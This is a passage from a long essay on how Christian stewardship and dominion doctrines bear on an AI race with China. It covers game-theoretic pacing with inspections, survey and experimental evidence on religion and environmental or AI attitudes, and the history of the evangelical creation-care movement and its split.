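It does change what the steward does when the rival holds back. A steward of all humanity who distrusts the rival still prefers pacing in that case, by 99 to 81, and so wants to match whatever the rival does. With these numbers, pacing is the better choice if the rival is more than about 59% likely to pace too. Reliable information about what the rival is doing could therefore be enough to keep this steward out of a race.

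National stewards are harder to satisfy, because each would still gain by cheating on a rival who keeps the agreement. But both prefer mutual pacing to a mutual race, so they have a reason to agree to inspections that remove the gain from cheating. Suppose that when a country is caught racing, its rival races too, early enough that both end up with 40, while a cheat who escapes notice still gets 72. Cheating then becomes worse than honest pacing once the chance of detection is above about 70%, so inspectors would need to be good but not perfect.

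Some people who want America to stay ahead have reached a similar conclusion. Mark Beall (2025), who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, told a House committee that June that the country should out-compete China commercially and militarily. He also said that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived," and that a deal with China might be possible if both sides could verify it.

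Thiel would presumably see the inspectors as the beginnings of a world government. That seems exaggerated at present, because only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they need enormous data centres. Inspectors could monitor those sites without reading anyone's keystrokes. His objection would be stronger if training became cheap enough to do in a small office, because inspectors would then have to monitor far more places.

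The example is heavily simplified. Real governments make repeated choices without knowing the exact risks. The gains from AI may not divide so neatly, and other countries could join the race. These calculations won't persuade an American leader who thinks racing carries almost no risk, whatever his religious beliefs.

### Whether this is a caricature of believers

Moore and Rodriguez could fairly object that they are not competitive nationalists. They never mentioned China, although they wrote about a race and about "nefarious actors." They also limited how America may win, and the limit applied even before its lead was secure. They plainly showed only one of the three marks of competitive nationalism, the belief that losing would be unacceptable. They opposed machines that nobody can control, even if a rival builds one first, which went further than Amodei, whose plan would regulate such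 work without ruling it out. Perrigo also noticed that they differed from the White House. Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China, and David Sacks, then his chief adviser on AI, had warned that regulation would endanger America's position in it.

Quoting only "We must win" therefore misrepresents Moore and Rodriguez. But their letter could still help the race, because they did not say which of their two demands should give way if they conflicted. Suppose intelligence officials told the president that a Chinese laboratory was a few months from building an uncontrollable system, and that America could build one first. He could cite the letter to justify going ahead, since there is no alternative to winning, or to justify refusing, since victory must not come at any cost.

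Their request to Trump does not resolve this. They suggested an advisory council that would include religious leaders and ethicists and consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They also wrote that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down. Trump could have created the council without slowing the race.

The two well-connected pastors may have endorsed the race only to get a hearing from a president already committed to it. Even that would be evidence of the race's strong appeal, since they would have judged that they could not ask him for caution without first promising him victory. Moore has since signed other statements on AI, so the letter may not reflect his final position.

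If Beijing made a firm offer to slow down together, with inspectors in both countries' data centres, the response of such leaders would show more clearly where they stand. Stewards of all humanity who raced only because they distrusted China would have good reason to accept, while competitive nationalists would want to secure the American lead first.

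## Whether doctrine changes what believers think: surveys and experiments

The arguments that stewardship supports restraint and that it feeds a race both depend on doctrine changing believers' minds. If followers take their views from a political party instead, it matters less how evangelical leaders would answer an offer from Beijing. Churchgoers could also choose a policy first and look for a verse to support it afterwards, much as Whitney thought medieval Christians had done with their machines. Researchers have tried since the 1980s to determine whether doctrine shapes believers' views or only justifies them, nearly always by studying attitudes to the environment. Pollsters have only recently begun to ask believers about AI.

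### Whether American Christians became greener

After White's essay, theologians wrote so much about care for creation that many observers thought the churches were changing. In *The Greening of Religion Hypothesis (Part One)*, Taylor (2016) named the claim that the world's religions are becoming more environmentally friendly. He thought it badly needed testing, because scholars and believers had gone looking for green readings of their traditions and sometimes invented them. With two colleagues, he then reviewed more than 700 articles. They concluded that, on balance, the evidence supported the thrust of White's thesis and did not support the greening of religion. They identified obstacles to environmental concern that included conservative theology and beliefs about God's control of natural events. They admitted that firm conclusions were difficult because the articles differed greatly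 in method and many were not statistical.

A more direct test is to track answers to the same questions over many years. Konisky (2017), in *The Greening of Christianity?*, did this with Gallup's environmental polls from 1990, 1991, 1999 and 2005 to 2015, according to Scientific American's *Christianity Is Not Getting Greener*. Christians' concern about the environment stayed level or fell over that time. The pattern was the same for Catholics, Protestants and other Christians, and for people who went to church often and those who seldom went.

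Konisky's result counts heavily against the idea that church members had followed their leaders. But Gallup did not ask detailed questions about denomination, and Konisky said that he could not explain the decline from these data. If politics was turning churchgoers away from environmental causes, their concern might have fallen further without sermons in favor of those causes. And because Gallup runs its environment poll in March, the series ends three months before Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*.

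### Theology and party

Konisky told Scientific American that earlier research had found party and ideology to be the strongest influences on Americans' environmental attitudes, though religion still mattered. The main difficulty in this field is separating the effects of religion from those of politics. Clements, McCright and Xiao pointed out in *Green Christians?* (2013) that several older studies had found Christians less concerned about the environment than other people but had not controlled for political ideology. Conservatives are more likely to go to church and less likely to worry about pollution, so those studies may have measured the effect of conservatism rather than Christianity.

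Clements and colleagues used environmental questions from the 2010 General Social Survey, a large national survey. Their sample was 1,430 people, 1,083 of them Christian. The researchers measured how dangerous people thought things like pesticides and car exhaust were, how willing they were to accept higher prices, higher taxes or a lower standard of living, and how often they recycled, saved water or drove less. Christians showed less concern than non-Christians, even with controls for political and demographic characteristics.

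That result fits White's thesis but does not test his explanation, because the survey had no question about dominion. It also compared Christians with people of no religion, who on White's account may have inherited the same attitudes. Older studies that included questions about mastery over nature had mixed results. Clements and colleagues list one that found no connection with environmental concern and others that found less concern among people who believed in mastery. Another found greater concern among people who believed in stewardship.

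White had also predicted that trustees would protect nature only while doing so required little sacrifice. Clements and colleagues found a similar pattern among Christians. The more religious ones did more at home, such as recycling, but did not hold greener attitudes, a measure that included willingness to pay for environmental protection. An earlier study they cite found that Mormons supported environmental protection more than other people did but were less willing to sacrifice for it. Neither finding shows that believers use stewardship as an excuse, because many people of no religion also prefer recycling to paying more tax.

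Comparing people within one party helps separate the effects of theology from those of party. A 2017 study by Arbuckle, reported in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon, 2026), found that evangelical, Black Protestant and Catholic Democrats were less concerned about the climate than Democrats with no religion, while Jewish Democrats were more concerned. Party affiliation can't explain these differences, but income, education and region might, and religious Democrats may also be less liberal than other Democrats.

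Saunders and colleagues studied 28 countries using survey data from 2023. People who regularly attended religious services generally saw climate change as less of a risk. Simply belonging to a religion made little difference, and the effect varied by country. People in mainly Christian countries, especially Protestant ones, also saw less risk than people in mainly Buddhist or Hindu ones, as White would have expected. But countries differ in so many other ways that this comparison can't isolate the effect of religion. The attendance finding suggests that what people hear and whom they meet at services may matter more than their creed. Some earlier international studies, which used measures such as prayer and the importance of God, found that religious people were more concerned about climate change.

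The connection between doctrine and environmental concern is different again where churches have not taken sides in a party dispute. Ho, Hui and Chan (2024), in *Environmentalism and Christian Values in Hong Kong*, surveyed Christians and non-Christians in a city where, they say, Christians have argued less about the environment. The Christians were more willing to make sacrifices for it, and the main drivers of their environmental concern were belief in stewardship and a sense that caring for the environment is part of Christian justice and love. The survey cannot show whether the beliefs or the concern came first, and the willingness did not reliably turn into action. But the results suggest that American findings partly reflect American conditions. The paper's review of research also mentions a study of Brazil in which evangelicals were greener than other people, and one of Taiwan in which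 faith made no difference.

### Believing in both stewardship and dominion

In a 2023 study by Deckman and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues summarize, over 80% of white evangelical Protestants considered it extremely or very important to live up to their God-given role as stewards. Almost half agreed that God had called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of society. Many must therefore have held both beliefs, although much of this research treats them as rivals, so that a person who holds one more strongly should hold the other less strongly.

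The second question, however, was about society, not nature. Someone can think Christians should lead governments, schools and businesses without thinking that God made forests for human use, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that evangelicals hold both of White's attitudes to nature. The result may matter more for AI, because the belief that Christians should take charge of society resembles the duty to build that Gloo's executives describe, and people who hold that belief could see a national lead in AI as something to secure for God.

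The figure of over 80% is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to campaign on stewardship. If so many white evangelicals already think they are stewards, and many of them oppose climate policy, then accepting the doctrine does not commit them to supporting the policy. A campaigner would have to persuade them that the doctrine applies to the case at hand.

### Experiments with Bible passages and a pope

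Surveys can't show whether a doctrine changes anyone's mind, because people who already care about nature may be drawn to green theology. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. With enough people, each group will have about the same mix of Republicans, churchgoers and pensioners, so a difference in their views afterwards most likely comes from the reading.

Shin and Preston (2021), in *Green as the gospel*, ran three studies with 1,389 people in total. The first was a survey of 292 people, according to the University of Illinois' announcement, *Study*. People who believed that God commands humans to care for the earth were more concerned about climate change, and those who believed that God gave them free use of it were less concerned. The strength of these links depended on how religious a person was.

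In the second study, an experiment with 588 people, Shin and Preston wrote mock articles around real Bible passages, one supporting stewardship and one supporting dominion, and gave a control group an unrelated article. Religious participants who read the stewardship article expressed more concern about climate change than the others. The dominion article did not produce a similar drop in concern.

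Preston called this "a very hopeful result," because religious messages seemed able to raise concern more easily than reduce it. There are less hopeful explanations. Participants answered the questions straight after reading, and some may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Guessing can't fully explain the result, since people who simply echoed the article should have become less concerned after reading about dominion, but they may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they didn't care. American Christians may also have heard the case for dominion so often that one more article had no effect.

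In the third study, 498 people read an article quoting Francis's encyclical, an article on his opposition to birth control, or an unrelated one. The birth control article tested whether merely being reminded of Francis was enough to change views on climate. Those who read about the encyclical believed more strongly in climate change and were more inclined to see it as a moral issue. The effect depended on how favourably they already viewed the pope.

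*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), by Nan Li and colleagues, examined responses to *Laudato si'* outside the laboratory, where people choose which news to follow and hear what others say about it. The study used national surveys from before and after the encyclical's publication. Overall, Americans who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned about climate change than those who had not. Awareness of it was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics, caught between their church and their political allies, tended to give the pope less credibility on climate change. Because people were not randomly assigned to hear of the encyclical, those who had heard of it may have differed from the others to begin with. But the pattern agrees with Shin and Preston's third study. A religious authority seems to move people who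 already trust him on the subject, and some of them trust him less when he contradicts their politics.

### The belief that God would not let humans destroy the Earth

Riedener argued that trusting God is no reason to stop taking precautions. Kane and Perry (2024), in *Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat*, studied whether people who trust God with the planet worry less about it. They first analysed a national survey of 5,321 Americans by the non-partisan Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), which included the statement "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth." The more strongly people agreed, the less likely they were to call climate change a major crisis, to think that humans cause it or to support policies against it. This remained true after Kane and Perry controlled for religion, politics and other characteristics.

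They then ran an experiment with 3,333 adults, randomly divided into three groups. One group read an invented article reporting that religious scholars agreed that God, not humanity, controls the Earth's future. Another read an almost identical article in which the scholars agreed that humanity, not God, is in control, and the control group read nothing. People who read that God was in control were less likely than those who read that humans were to see climate change as a major problem, to think that it required new policies, and to ask for climate information from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US weather and ocean agency. The last measure is valuable because it records a small action, not only stated opinions.

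The experiment is the best evidence available that a religious belief can change views on a disaster independently of party. But in *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth’s Future Saps Their Concern*, their own account of the research, Kane and Perry report that the article putting humans in control had a stronger effect than the one putting God in control. The gap between the two groups therefore came largely from people who became more worried, and the experiment doesn't show that a pastor who preaches God's control makes a congregation much more complacent than it was before. In Shin and Preston's experiment, too, the message that raised concern worked better.

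For someone who wants churches to support limits on AI, this result is more promising than the survey evidence. Kane and Perry quote a Republican congressman, Tim Walberg, who told a meeting in 2017 that if climate change was a real problem, God "can take care of it." A believer could say the same about AI, and the statement about destroying the Earth applies to both. Stressing human responsibility might therefore help campaigners. But the scholars in the article were fictional and all agreed, while members of a real congregation can usually find a preacher who disagrees.

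### What believers tell pollsters about AI

Most pollsters who ask about AI publish the answers by party and age but not by religion. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that, of the 5,119 adults the Pew Research Center surveyed in February 2026, 16% expected AI's impact on society to be positive and 40% expected it to be negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks its results down by party, age and use of AI. Surveys focused on believers come mostly from organisations that serve churches and seldom ask about catastrophe.

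Barna, a Christian research firm working with Gloo, has asked the broadest questions. Its *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports that practising Christians are more hopeful about AI than Americans overall and just as worried. Among practising Christians, 62% said AI was making the world a better place, against 53% of all adults, and 66% said it was improving their own lives. But 57% called it a threat, the same share as among all adults. Among pastors, 72% called it a threat.

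People who called AI a threat may have meant almost anything, from lost jobs to chatbots that give spiritual advice. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports on surveys from the same project, of 1,514 adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors that December. As the headline suggests, many of them worried about AI's effect on faith. Gloo has a commercial interest in the finding that Christians welcome the technology, though the figures on threat don't help its sales. The fifteen-point gap between pastors and practising Christians matters to campaigners because clergy who sign statements on AI may be more worried than the people they speak for. Konisky found a similar gap between leaders and members on the environment.

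Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring doctrine. Lifeway, which belongs to the Southern Baptist Convention's publisher, surveyed 1,200 Protestants who attend services at least monthly, and it identifies evangelicals by their beliefs instead of by what they call themselves. Of those with evangelical beliefs, 67% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, against 55% of the rest. Doctrine seems to matter here, but the question almost guaranteed that result, because people with stricter beliefs about Christianity are likely to worry more about anything that might change it. A person can also worry about chatbots writing sermons badly without fearing that AI will end civilisation. Worry about AI's influence on religion is not confined to the devout. In a 2025 Pew survey, described in Church Times' *Most Americans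 in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025), 73% of Americans thought AI should play no role in advising people about faith in God.

These surveys also do not show whether Pope Leo's encyclical has changed Catholic opinion. ACS Technologies' *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) compares Catholics' views with the pope's, but the church software company surveyed people in March 2026, two months before he published the encyclical. Its figures could serve as a baseline if the company asked the same questions again.

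Even if every pollster reported religion, party could explain differences in opinion between religious groups. In a July 2026 Marquette Law School poll, 66% of born-again Protestants intended to vote for a Republican for Congress and 27% for a Democrat. Among people with no religion, 20% preferred the Republican and 61% the Democrat. Two months later, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too quickly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. If religion made no difference to this opinion among people of the same party, about 60% of born-again Protestants who favour one of the two parties would hold it, compared with about 71% of their counterparts with no religion. Without the party figures, that gap would look like an effect of religion.

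By the same calculation, party alone should have made the evangelicals in Lifeway's survey less worried than other churchgoers, but they were more worried, at least about AI's effect on Christianity.

### The nation's role and cooperation abroad

PRRI has asked Americans whether God has granted their country a special role in human history. No other question in a regular poll comes closer to the idea that God has entrusted power to the nation. Religion News Service (2026) reports that about 44% now agree, down more than 15 points since the mid-2010s. Among white evangelical Protestants, agreement rose seven points to 75%. PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250* reports that most Latter-day Saints, Hispanic Protestants and Black Protestants also agree.

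Democrats' agreement with the phrase fell from 60% in 2012 to 27% in 2026. This is more likely because the phrase came to sound Republican than because scripture led so many of them to revise their theology of history in fourteen years. Some religious beliefs about the nation may now be closer to party slogans than to doctrine.

PRRI also found that seven in ten Americans would rather the United States cooperated with other nations, but fewer than half of white evangelicals and of Republicans agreed. A joint slowdown with China would be a very demanding form of cooperation. White evangelicals are also unusually loyal to Trump, who would have to negotiate it. A Pew poll reported in The Christian Post's *White Evangelicals backing GOP midterm candidates, but other religious groups favor Democrats* (2026) found that they were the only religious group in which most people approved of him, even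 after a 20-point fall. This combination makes them the hardest large religious group to win over to an international agreement, unless Trump proposes it.

Surveys of Black Protestants could help show whether belief in a chosen nation makes people favour an AI race with China. Most Black Protestants think God gave America a special role, but they vote mainly for Democrats. If the doctrine matters, they should care more than other Democrats about staying ahead of China. If party matters more, they should answer much as other Democrats do. A pollster could test this by adding one question on AI to a survey that already records religion and party.

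### Concern about AI and fear of falling behind

Most Americans already worry about the dangers of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September 2026, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked what American companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development."

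That wording mentions a drawback but not a rival country. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports on a Politico poll from the same month that did mention rivals. In that poll, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries. Trump's voters especially prioritized keeping the lead. The two polls used different samples and asked about different policies, so the mention of other countries can't explain the whole difference. But the difference between 86% and an even split is large, and it is what one would expect if many people think a slowdown is harmless until somebody reminds them of China.

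Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half gave competition with China the same importance. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about human control, according to Labow, but disagreed more about competition with other countries. Because respondents did not have to choose between the two aims, politicians who want to race and those who want to wait can both claim support from the same voters.

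No large poll appears to have asked Americans to choose between an AI slowdown and a lead over China and then reported the answers by religion. Until one does, claims that evangelicals favour or reject the race will rest on what their leaders say and how evangelicals vote.

### The missing experiment on AI

No one appears to have published an experiment on whether a message about stewardship changes people's views on AI. The nearest thing is a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes attempts to block state laws on AI. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed nearly 6,200 voters quotations about AI without the speakers' names. Some of the voters came from a national sample and others from six mostly Republican states. Among voters nationally, 60% agreed with Pope Leo that people who build AI must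 "cultivate moral discernment" and design systems that show reverence for life. Only 35% agreed with David Sacks that America must do everything it can to help its companies win, including cutting red tape, and 21% disagreed. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation did worst, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

The comparison was uneven because Leo asked engineers to be conscientious, which requires nothing of the reader, while Sacks called for particular policies that many people dislike for reasons unrelated to China. The results don't measure Leo's authority, since voters didn't know who was speaking, and Toscano and Stone did not measure whether reading a quotation changed anyone's view of a law. Andreessen's poor showing is more informative because his statement is a secular version of the duty to build, which few voters seem to feel, at least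 when someone states it so bluntly.

A proper test would resemble Kane and Perry's. One group would read a pastor's argument that people hold the world in trust and may not gamble with it. A second would read the same argument followed by a warning that China will not wait. A third would read a secular case for caution, to show whether the religious language adds anything, and a control group would read nothing. All four groups would then say whether they supported a waiting period for the most powerful models if it meant that a Chinese company might catch up. Asking only whether AI worries them would be of little use, since most people are already worried.

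The test would need a large sample. If one American adult in seven is a white evangelical, a national sample of 4,000 would contain about 570 of them, or roughly 140 in each group. At that size, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 12 percentage points, so a real effect of five or six points would probably go undetected. Researchers would do better to recruit several thousand churchgoers and compare Republicans only with other Republicans.

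Researchers should also question the same people again some weeks later, after exposing some of them to a rebuttal. Participants in the climate experiments read a single article and then answered questions, without hearing a politician or radio host call the article a trick by their opponents. Evangelicals who supported action on climate change faced that kind of opposition from within their own movement.

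## How the evangelical creation-care movement formed and split

Evangelicals who wanted action on climate change called their cause creation care. Between 1993 and 2006 they founded an organisation, helped win a fight in Congress and persuaded 86 prominent leaders to call for a law limiting carbon emissions. Other evangelicals, who also spoke of stewardship, immediately attacked the campaign. By July 2010, when the Senate gave up on a climate bill, some of the signers had backed away, and scepticism about climate change had become normal among white evangelicals.

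### Early sympathy and a first victory

Francis Schaeffer's view that humans are nature's stewards was common among conservative evangelicals in 1970. The historian Neall Pogue found that they held it from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. Trollinger's *The Nature of the Religious Right* is an interview in which Pogue, discussing his book of that name, explained that they kept their distance from secular environmentalists but did not oppose protecting nature. They thought people could use the earth's resources as long as they did so sparingly. A logging company, for example, could cut timber for houses if it left enough trees for the forest to keep growing.

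This sympathy was probably not deep. Pogue had trouble finding statements on the subject. When he asked for one pastor's sermons on the environment, a secretary who had heard the pastor every Sunday laughed and said there were none. Pogue's best evidence comes from school textbooks, because Christian publishers such as Bob Jones University Press and A Beka tried to print what conservative evangelicals already agreed on. According to Branch's review of the book, their textbooks at first showed some concern for the environment and later cast doubt on the science. A Beka's 1993 high school science textbook included the rhyme "Roses are red, violets are blue / They both grow better with more CO2."

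In 1992 Al Gore published *Earth in the Balance*, and governments agreed on a United Nations climate change treaty. By then, conservative think tanks were telling evangelicals that climate change was not real and that policies against it would do harm, and people with greener views met with ridicule. Robert Dugan, the Washington lobbyist for the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), a fellowship of more than 40 smaller denominations, had seen nothing wrong with saving the environment. Pogue says Dugan became unsure what to believe and dropped the subject. Pogue suspects that many others still hold the older view but keep quiet about it. Dugan may have been one of them, because he signed the evangelical statement on climate change in 2006, after leaving the job. His name appears in the full list of signers in the Ethikinstitut's *Climate Change*, a German translation of the statement.

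The movement's main organisation, the Evangelical Environmental Network, began in 1993. Catholic bishops, mainline Protestants and a Jewish environmental group were forming a National Religious Partnership for the Environment and had no evangelical counterpart, so they asked Ron Sider, an evangelical known for his work on poverty, and others like him to create one. *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles, 2015) gives the fullest history of what followed.

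Three years later, conservatives in Congress tried to weaken the Endangered Species Act. Calvin DeWitt, a professor of environmental studies who had helped found the network, told the *New York Times* that the Act was "the Noah's ark of our day." Evangelicals bought advertisements and appeared on late-night talk shows, and the Act survived. Bean and Teles doubt that the campaign changed many votes, because members of Congress divided much as expected. But environmental foundations concluded that a handful of evangelical speakers could influence a national debate, and that with more speakers they could influence a bigger one. Bean and Teles think this was the wrong lesson, because protecting species had not provoked the organised opposition that a limit on carbon would.

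### From a car tour to a call for legislation

Jim Ball, who became the network's director in 2000, thought climate change was the most important environmental problem but knew it would be hard to explain to evangelicals. They usually came to creation care through their own experience of nature, where they could see a threatened bird and the wood it lived in, but the link between a car journey and a flood abroad is indirect. In 2002 Ball drove a hybrid car from Austin to Washington with the slogan "What Would Jesus Drive?" The campaign drew more than 4,000 press reports. That July, at a meeting in Oxford, the British climate scientist John Houghton, himself an evangelical, convinced Richard Cizik about climate change. Cizik, who now held Dugan's old job as the NAE's lobbyist, described the experience as a conversion.

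Ball planned to win over the heads of evangelical institutions and, as he put it, "borrow their relationship with their constituencies." He expected these leaders to pass the ideas on to ordinary churchgoers. In June 2004 the network held a meeting at Sandy Cove with the NAE and *Christianity Today*, the leading magazine for moderate evangelicals. Those present promised to discuss climate change and aim for a consensus statement within a year. In October the NAE's board adopted a public policy document, "For the Health of the Nation," that included care for creation among its principles.

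The consensus on climate change never came. Instead, on 8 February 2006, the network launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative with a statement that its 86 signers endorsed as individuals. They included Rick Warren, the author of *The Purpose Driven Life*, Duane Litfin, the president of Wheaton College, and the heads of World Vision and the Salvation Army in the United States. According to Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006), 34 of them sat on the NAE's board or executive committee. (The magazine was not a neutral observer, since its editor had signed too.)

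The signers wrote that humans were causing climate change, that it would hurt the poor most, that Christian convictions required a response, and that governments, companies and churches should act immediately. They gave three religious reasons: damage to God's world is an offence against God, Christians have a duty to love their neighbours, and climate change is the latest evidence that people have failed in their stewardship. They asked for a federal law to cut carbon dioxide emissions across the whole economy, preferably by cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. They praised BP, Shell and Duke Energy for taking innovative measures ahead of the government.

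An English text of the statement in *Faith-based statements on Climate Change* includes the admission that "everything hinges on the scientific data." The admission was honest, but it made the campaign easier to attack, because opponents who could make churchgoers doubt the science did not have to dispute the duty of stewardship.

Ball put the cost of the advertising and publicity at close to half a million dollars. The money came from a $500,000 grant from the National Religious Partnership, and Ball said the Hewlett Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Pew Charitable Trusts had also contributed. The campaign bought full-page newspaper advertisements and spots on Fox News and Christian radio, and planned local television advertisements in states such as Kansas and Tennessee. The network had also paid for a poll of 1,000 evangelical and born-again Protestants, in which about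 750 supported goals like reducing global warming or protecting wilderness, but only about 250 supported them strongly. Ball expected the figures to "shoot right up" once evangelicals were convinced that warming was happening.

### Stewardship as free enterprise

Calvin Beisner, a conservative theologian, had argued since the 1980s that free markets did more for the poor than the policies Sider preferred. He feared that the network would lead to more government control of the economy and published a critique of the movement in 1997. Two years later he began working with Robert Sirico, a Catholic priest who had founded the Acton Institute, a think tank on religion and free markets. The institute brought together twenty-five clergy, theologians, economists, scientists and policy experts in West Cornwall, Connecticut, and their meeting led to the Cornwall Declaration of 2000. About 1,500 people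 signed it, according to Bean and Teles. Two of the most influential signers were James Dobson, the founder of the radio ministry Focus on the Family, and Charles Colson, who ran a ministry to prisoners.

*The Cornwall Declaration on Environmental Stewardship* describes human beings as "producers and stewards" whose work can add to the earth's abundance. It argues that societies have to grow rich before they can afford a clean environment, so policies that slow growth hurt nature as well as the poor. It favors relying on private property as far as possible, because owners have a natural incentive to care for what is theirs, and keeping any collective action local.

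The argument about poverty is serious, and the 2006 signers had to answer it. The argument about property fits less well with stewardship, because a steward looks after what belongs to someone else. A farmer's incentive to protect his own field also gives him no reason to limit smoke that drifts over other people's fields. But the Declaration did offer a method, unlike many religious statements, which offered only an attitude. Bill Anderson, an economist who advised the group that grew out of the Declaration, said that people who appealed to stewardship "don't have a mechanism for how to be stewards."

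The signers also explained how they distinguished real environmental problems from exaggerated ones. They described real problems, such as bad sanitation and smoke from burning wood and dung, as proven, often local, worst in poor countries and worth the cost of solving. They described exaggerated problems as speculative, "global and cataclysmic in scope," of concern mainly to environmentalists in rich countries, and very expensive to prevent. They put fear of destructive man-made global warming in the exaggerated group. These tests are a reasonable guide to where to spend money first, but they can't separate a false alarm about a global disaster from a true one, since any disaster that has not yet happened is speculative. Warnings about catastrophic AI risk would also fail most of these tests.

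Beisner's side did little more until the network took up climate change. In autumn 2005 he started the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance with help from the Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow, a group that opposed environmental regulation. He renamed it the Cornwall Alliance the next year. According to ReligionLink, critics of the Alliance complained that the oil industry had paid some of its supporters. Its allies complained in turn that the Hewlett Foundation, which funded evangelical climate work, also funded family planning, and suggested that evangelicals who took its money would end up supporting population control. The Hewlett complaint was probably more damaging because it connected creation care with abortion, the issue on which evangelicals were most united.

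In January 2006, a few weeks before the launch, Dobson, Colson, Beisner and 19 others wrote to the NAE. The letter, which Grist's *Jesus interruptus* reproduces in full, was moderate in tone. The signers said they cared about God's creation, but that global warming was "not a consensus issue" and the NAE should take no official position on it. Beisner's alliance then telephoned the heads of member denominations. The NAE announced it would take no stand, and Cizik removed his name from the statement. He told *Christianity Today* that he wanted to show "an accommodating spirit" to those who did not yet accept the science.

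The letter's signers had asked for very little, so their request was easy to grant. But the network had sought the NAE's support for years, and it now had to launch its campaign without the association or its lobbyist.

Beisner told Baptist News that energy taxes would fall hardest on the poor, who spend nearly all their income on necessities. He also warned both sides against presenting the debate as "an area of moral conflict between the people of God," but his own organisation abandoned that restraint in 2010.

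### The campaign against Cizik

Cizik kept speaking about climate change, and in May 2006 *Vanity Fair* featured him in its "Green Issue." The same month, Dobson told his radio audience of millions that evangelicals who took up environmental causes would divide the movement and "destroy the U.S. economy." At a hearing on global warming in February 2007, Senator Joe Lieberman named Cizik and Ball as leaders who thought the earth was in danger. Senator James Inhofe replied that the NAE had rejected Cizik's ideas. Leith Anderson, the NAE's interim president, said he had never heard of any such rejection.

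On 1 March 2007, Dobson and 24 others asked the NAE's board to rein in Cizik or encourage him to resign. Christianity Today's *Dobson, Others Seek Ouster of NAE Vice President* (2007) quotes their complaint of a "relentless campaign" on global warming and reports that none of them belonged to the association. They also said he was drawing attention away from "the great moral issues of our time." Anderson publicly supported Cizik, and the board kept him.

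Cizik's critics disagreed about how to oppose him. Christianity Today's *Climate Change Is Here to Stay* (2007) reports that Richard Land, who headed the Southern Baptist Convention's policy office, had signed the 2006 letter but refused to sign this one. He thought Christians should not publicly threaten the job of someone they disagreed with. He added that Cizik was "well in advance of his constituency," a more serious criticism than Dobson's because it was about what churchgoers believed.

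Land seems to have been less gentle within his own denomination. In March 2008 Jonathan Merritt, a young Southern Baptist writer, published a declaration on climate change with the support of the Convention's president and three former officials. Merritt recalled that just before the launch, a member of Land's staff phoned to warn him that if he went ahead, Land would email every Southern Baptist on his list to challenge Merritt's right to speak for them. This is Merritt's account of a message relayed by Land's staff, but it shows how much Land's office cared about who represented Southern Baptists.

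Cizik lost his job in December 2008 over a different subject. On 2 December he gave a radio interview to Terry Gross of *Fresh Air*, mostly about the environment. He also said that he was ready to accept civil unions for same-sex couples and that he had voted for Barack Obama in the primary. He resigned eight days later. In Christianity Today's *NAE President Leith Anderson on Richard Cizik’s Resignation* (2008), Anderson said the cause "was not the part about the environment." Gross later said, in Fresh Air's *Ousted Evangelical Reflects On Faith, Future* (2010), that she knew of no other guest who had lost a job because of an interview with her.

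Anderson's explanation is believable, because he had defended Cizik on climate change the year before. Opponents of climate policy still treated the resignation as a victory. Tony Perkins, head of the Family Research Council and a signer of the 2007 letter, told his readers that people who walk "through the green door of environmentalism" risk losing their sense of direction. More than fifty evangelicals wrote in support of Cizik's work after he had left, according to Christianity Today's *What Cizik's Resignation Means for Creation Care* (2008).

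### The end of the climate bill

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill with only eight Republican votes. It was the first climate bill to get through either chamber. That October, Republican senator Lindsey Graham joined Democrat John Kerry in calling for a Senate version. Meanwhile the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, was threatening to run candidates against Republicans who cooperated with President Obama, and conservative broadcasters were attacking the bill as another expansion of big government.

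In June 2010 the Cornwall Alliance released "Resisting the Green Dragon," a set of videos and materials for congregations, which it made with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Well-known Christian leaders warned viewers that environmentalism was a spiritual danger to them and their children. The Alliance now presented the debate as the moral conflict that Beisner had warned against in 2006. Graham reversed his position that summer, saying the science no longer persuaded him, and Senate leaders abandoned the bill in July.

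The religious campaign probably did not decide the outcome. According to Bean and Teles, the main target of the wider conservative effort was Obama's health care reform, and Republican senators had good reason to fear the Tea Party regardless of their pastors' views. The Evangelical Climate Initiative failed in the narrower sense that, by 2010, it could not make a vote for the bill safe for conservative Republicans, as its funders had wanted.

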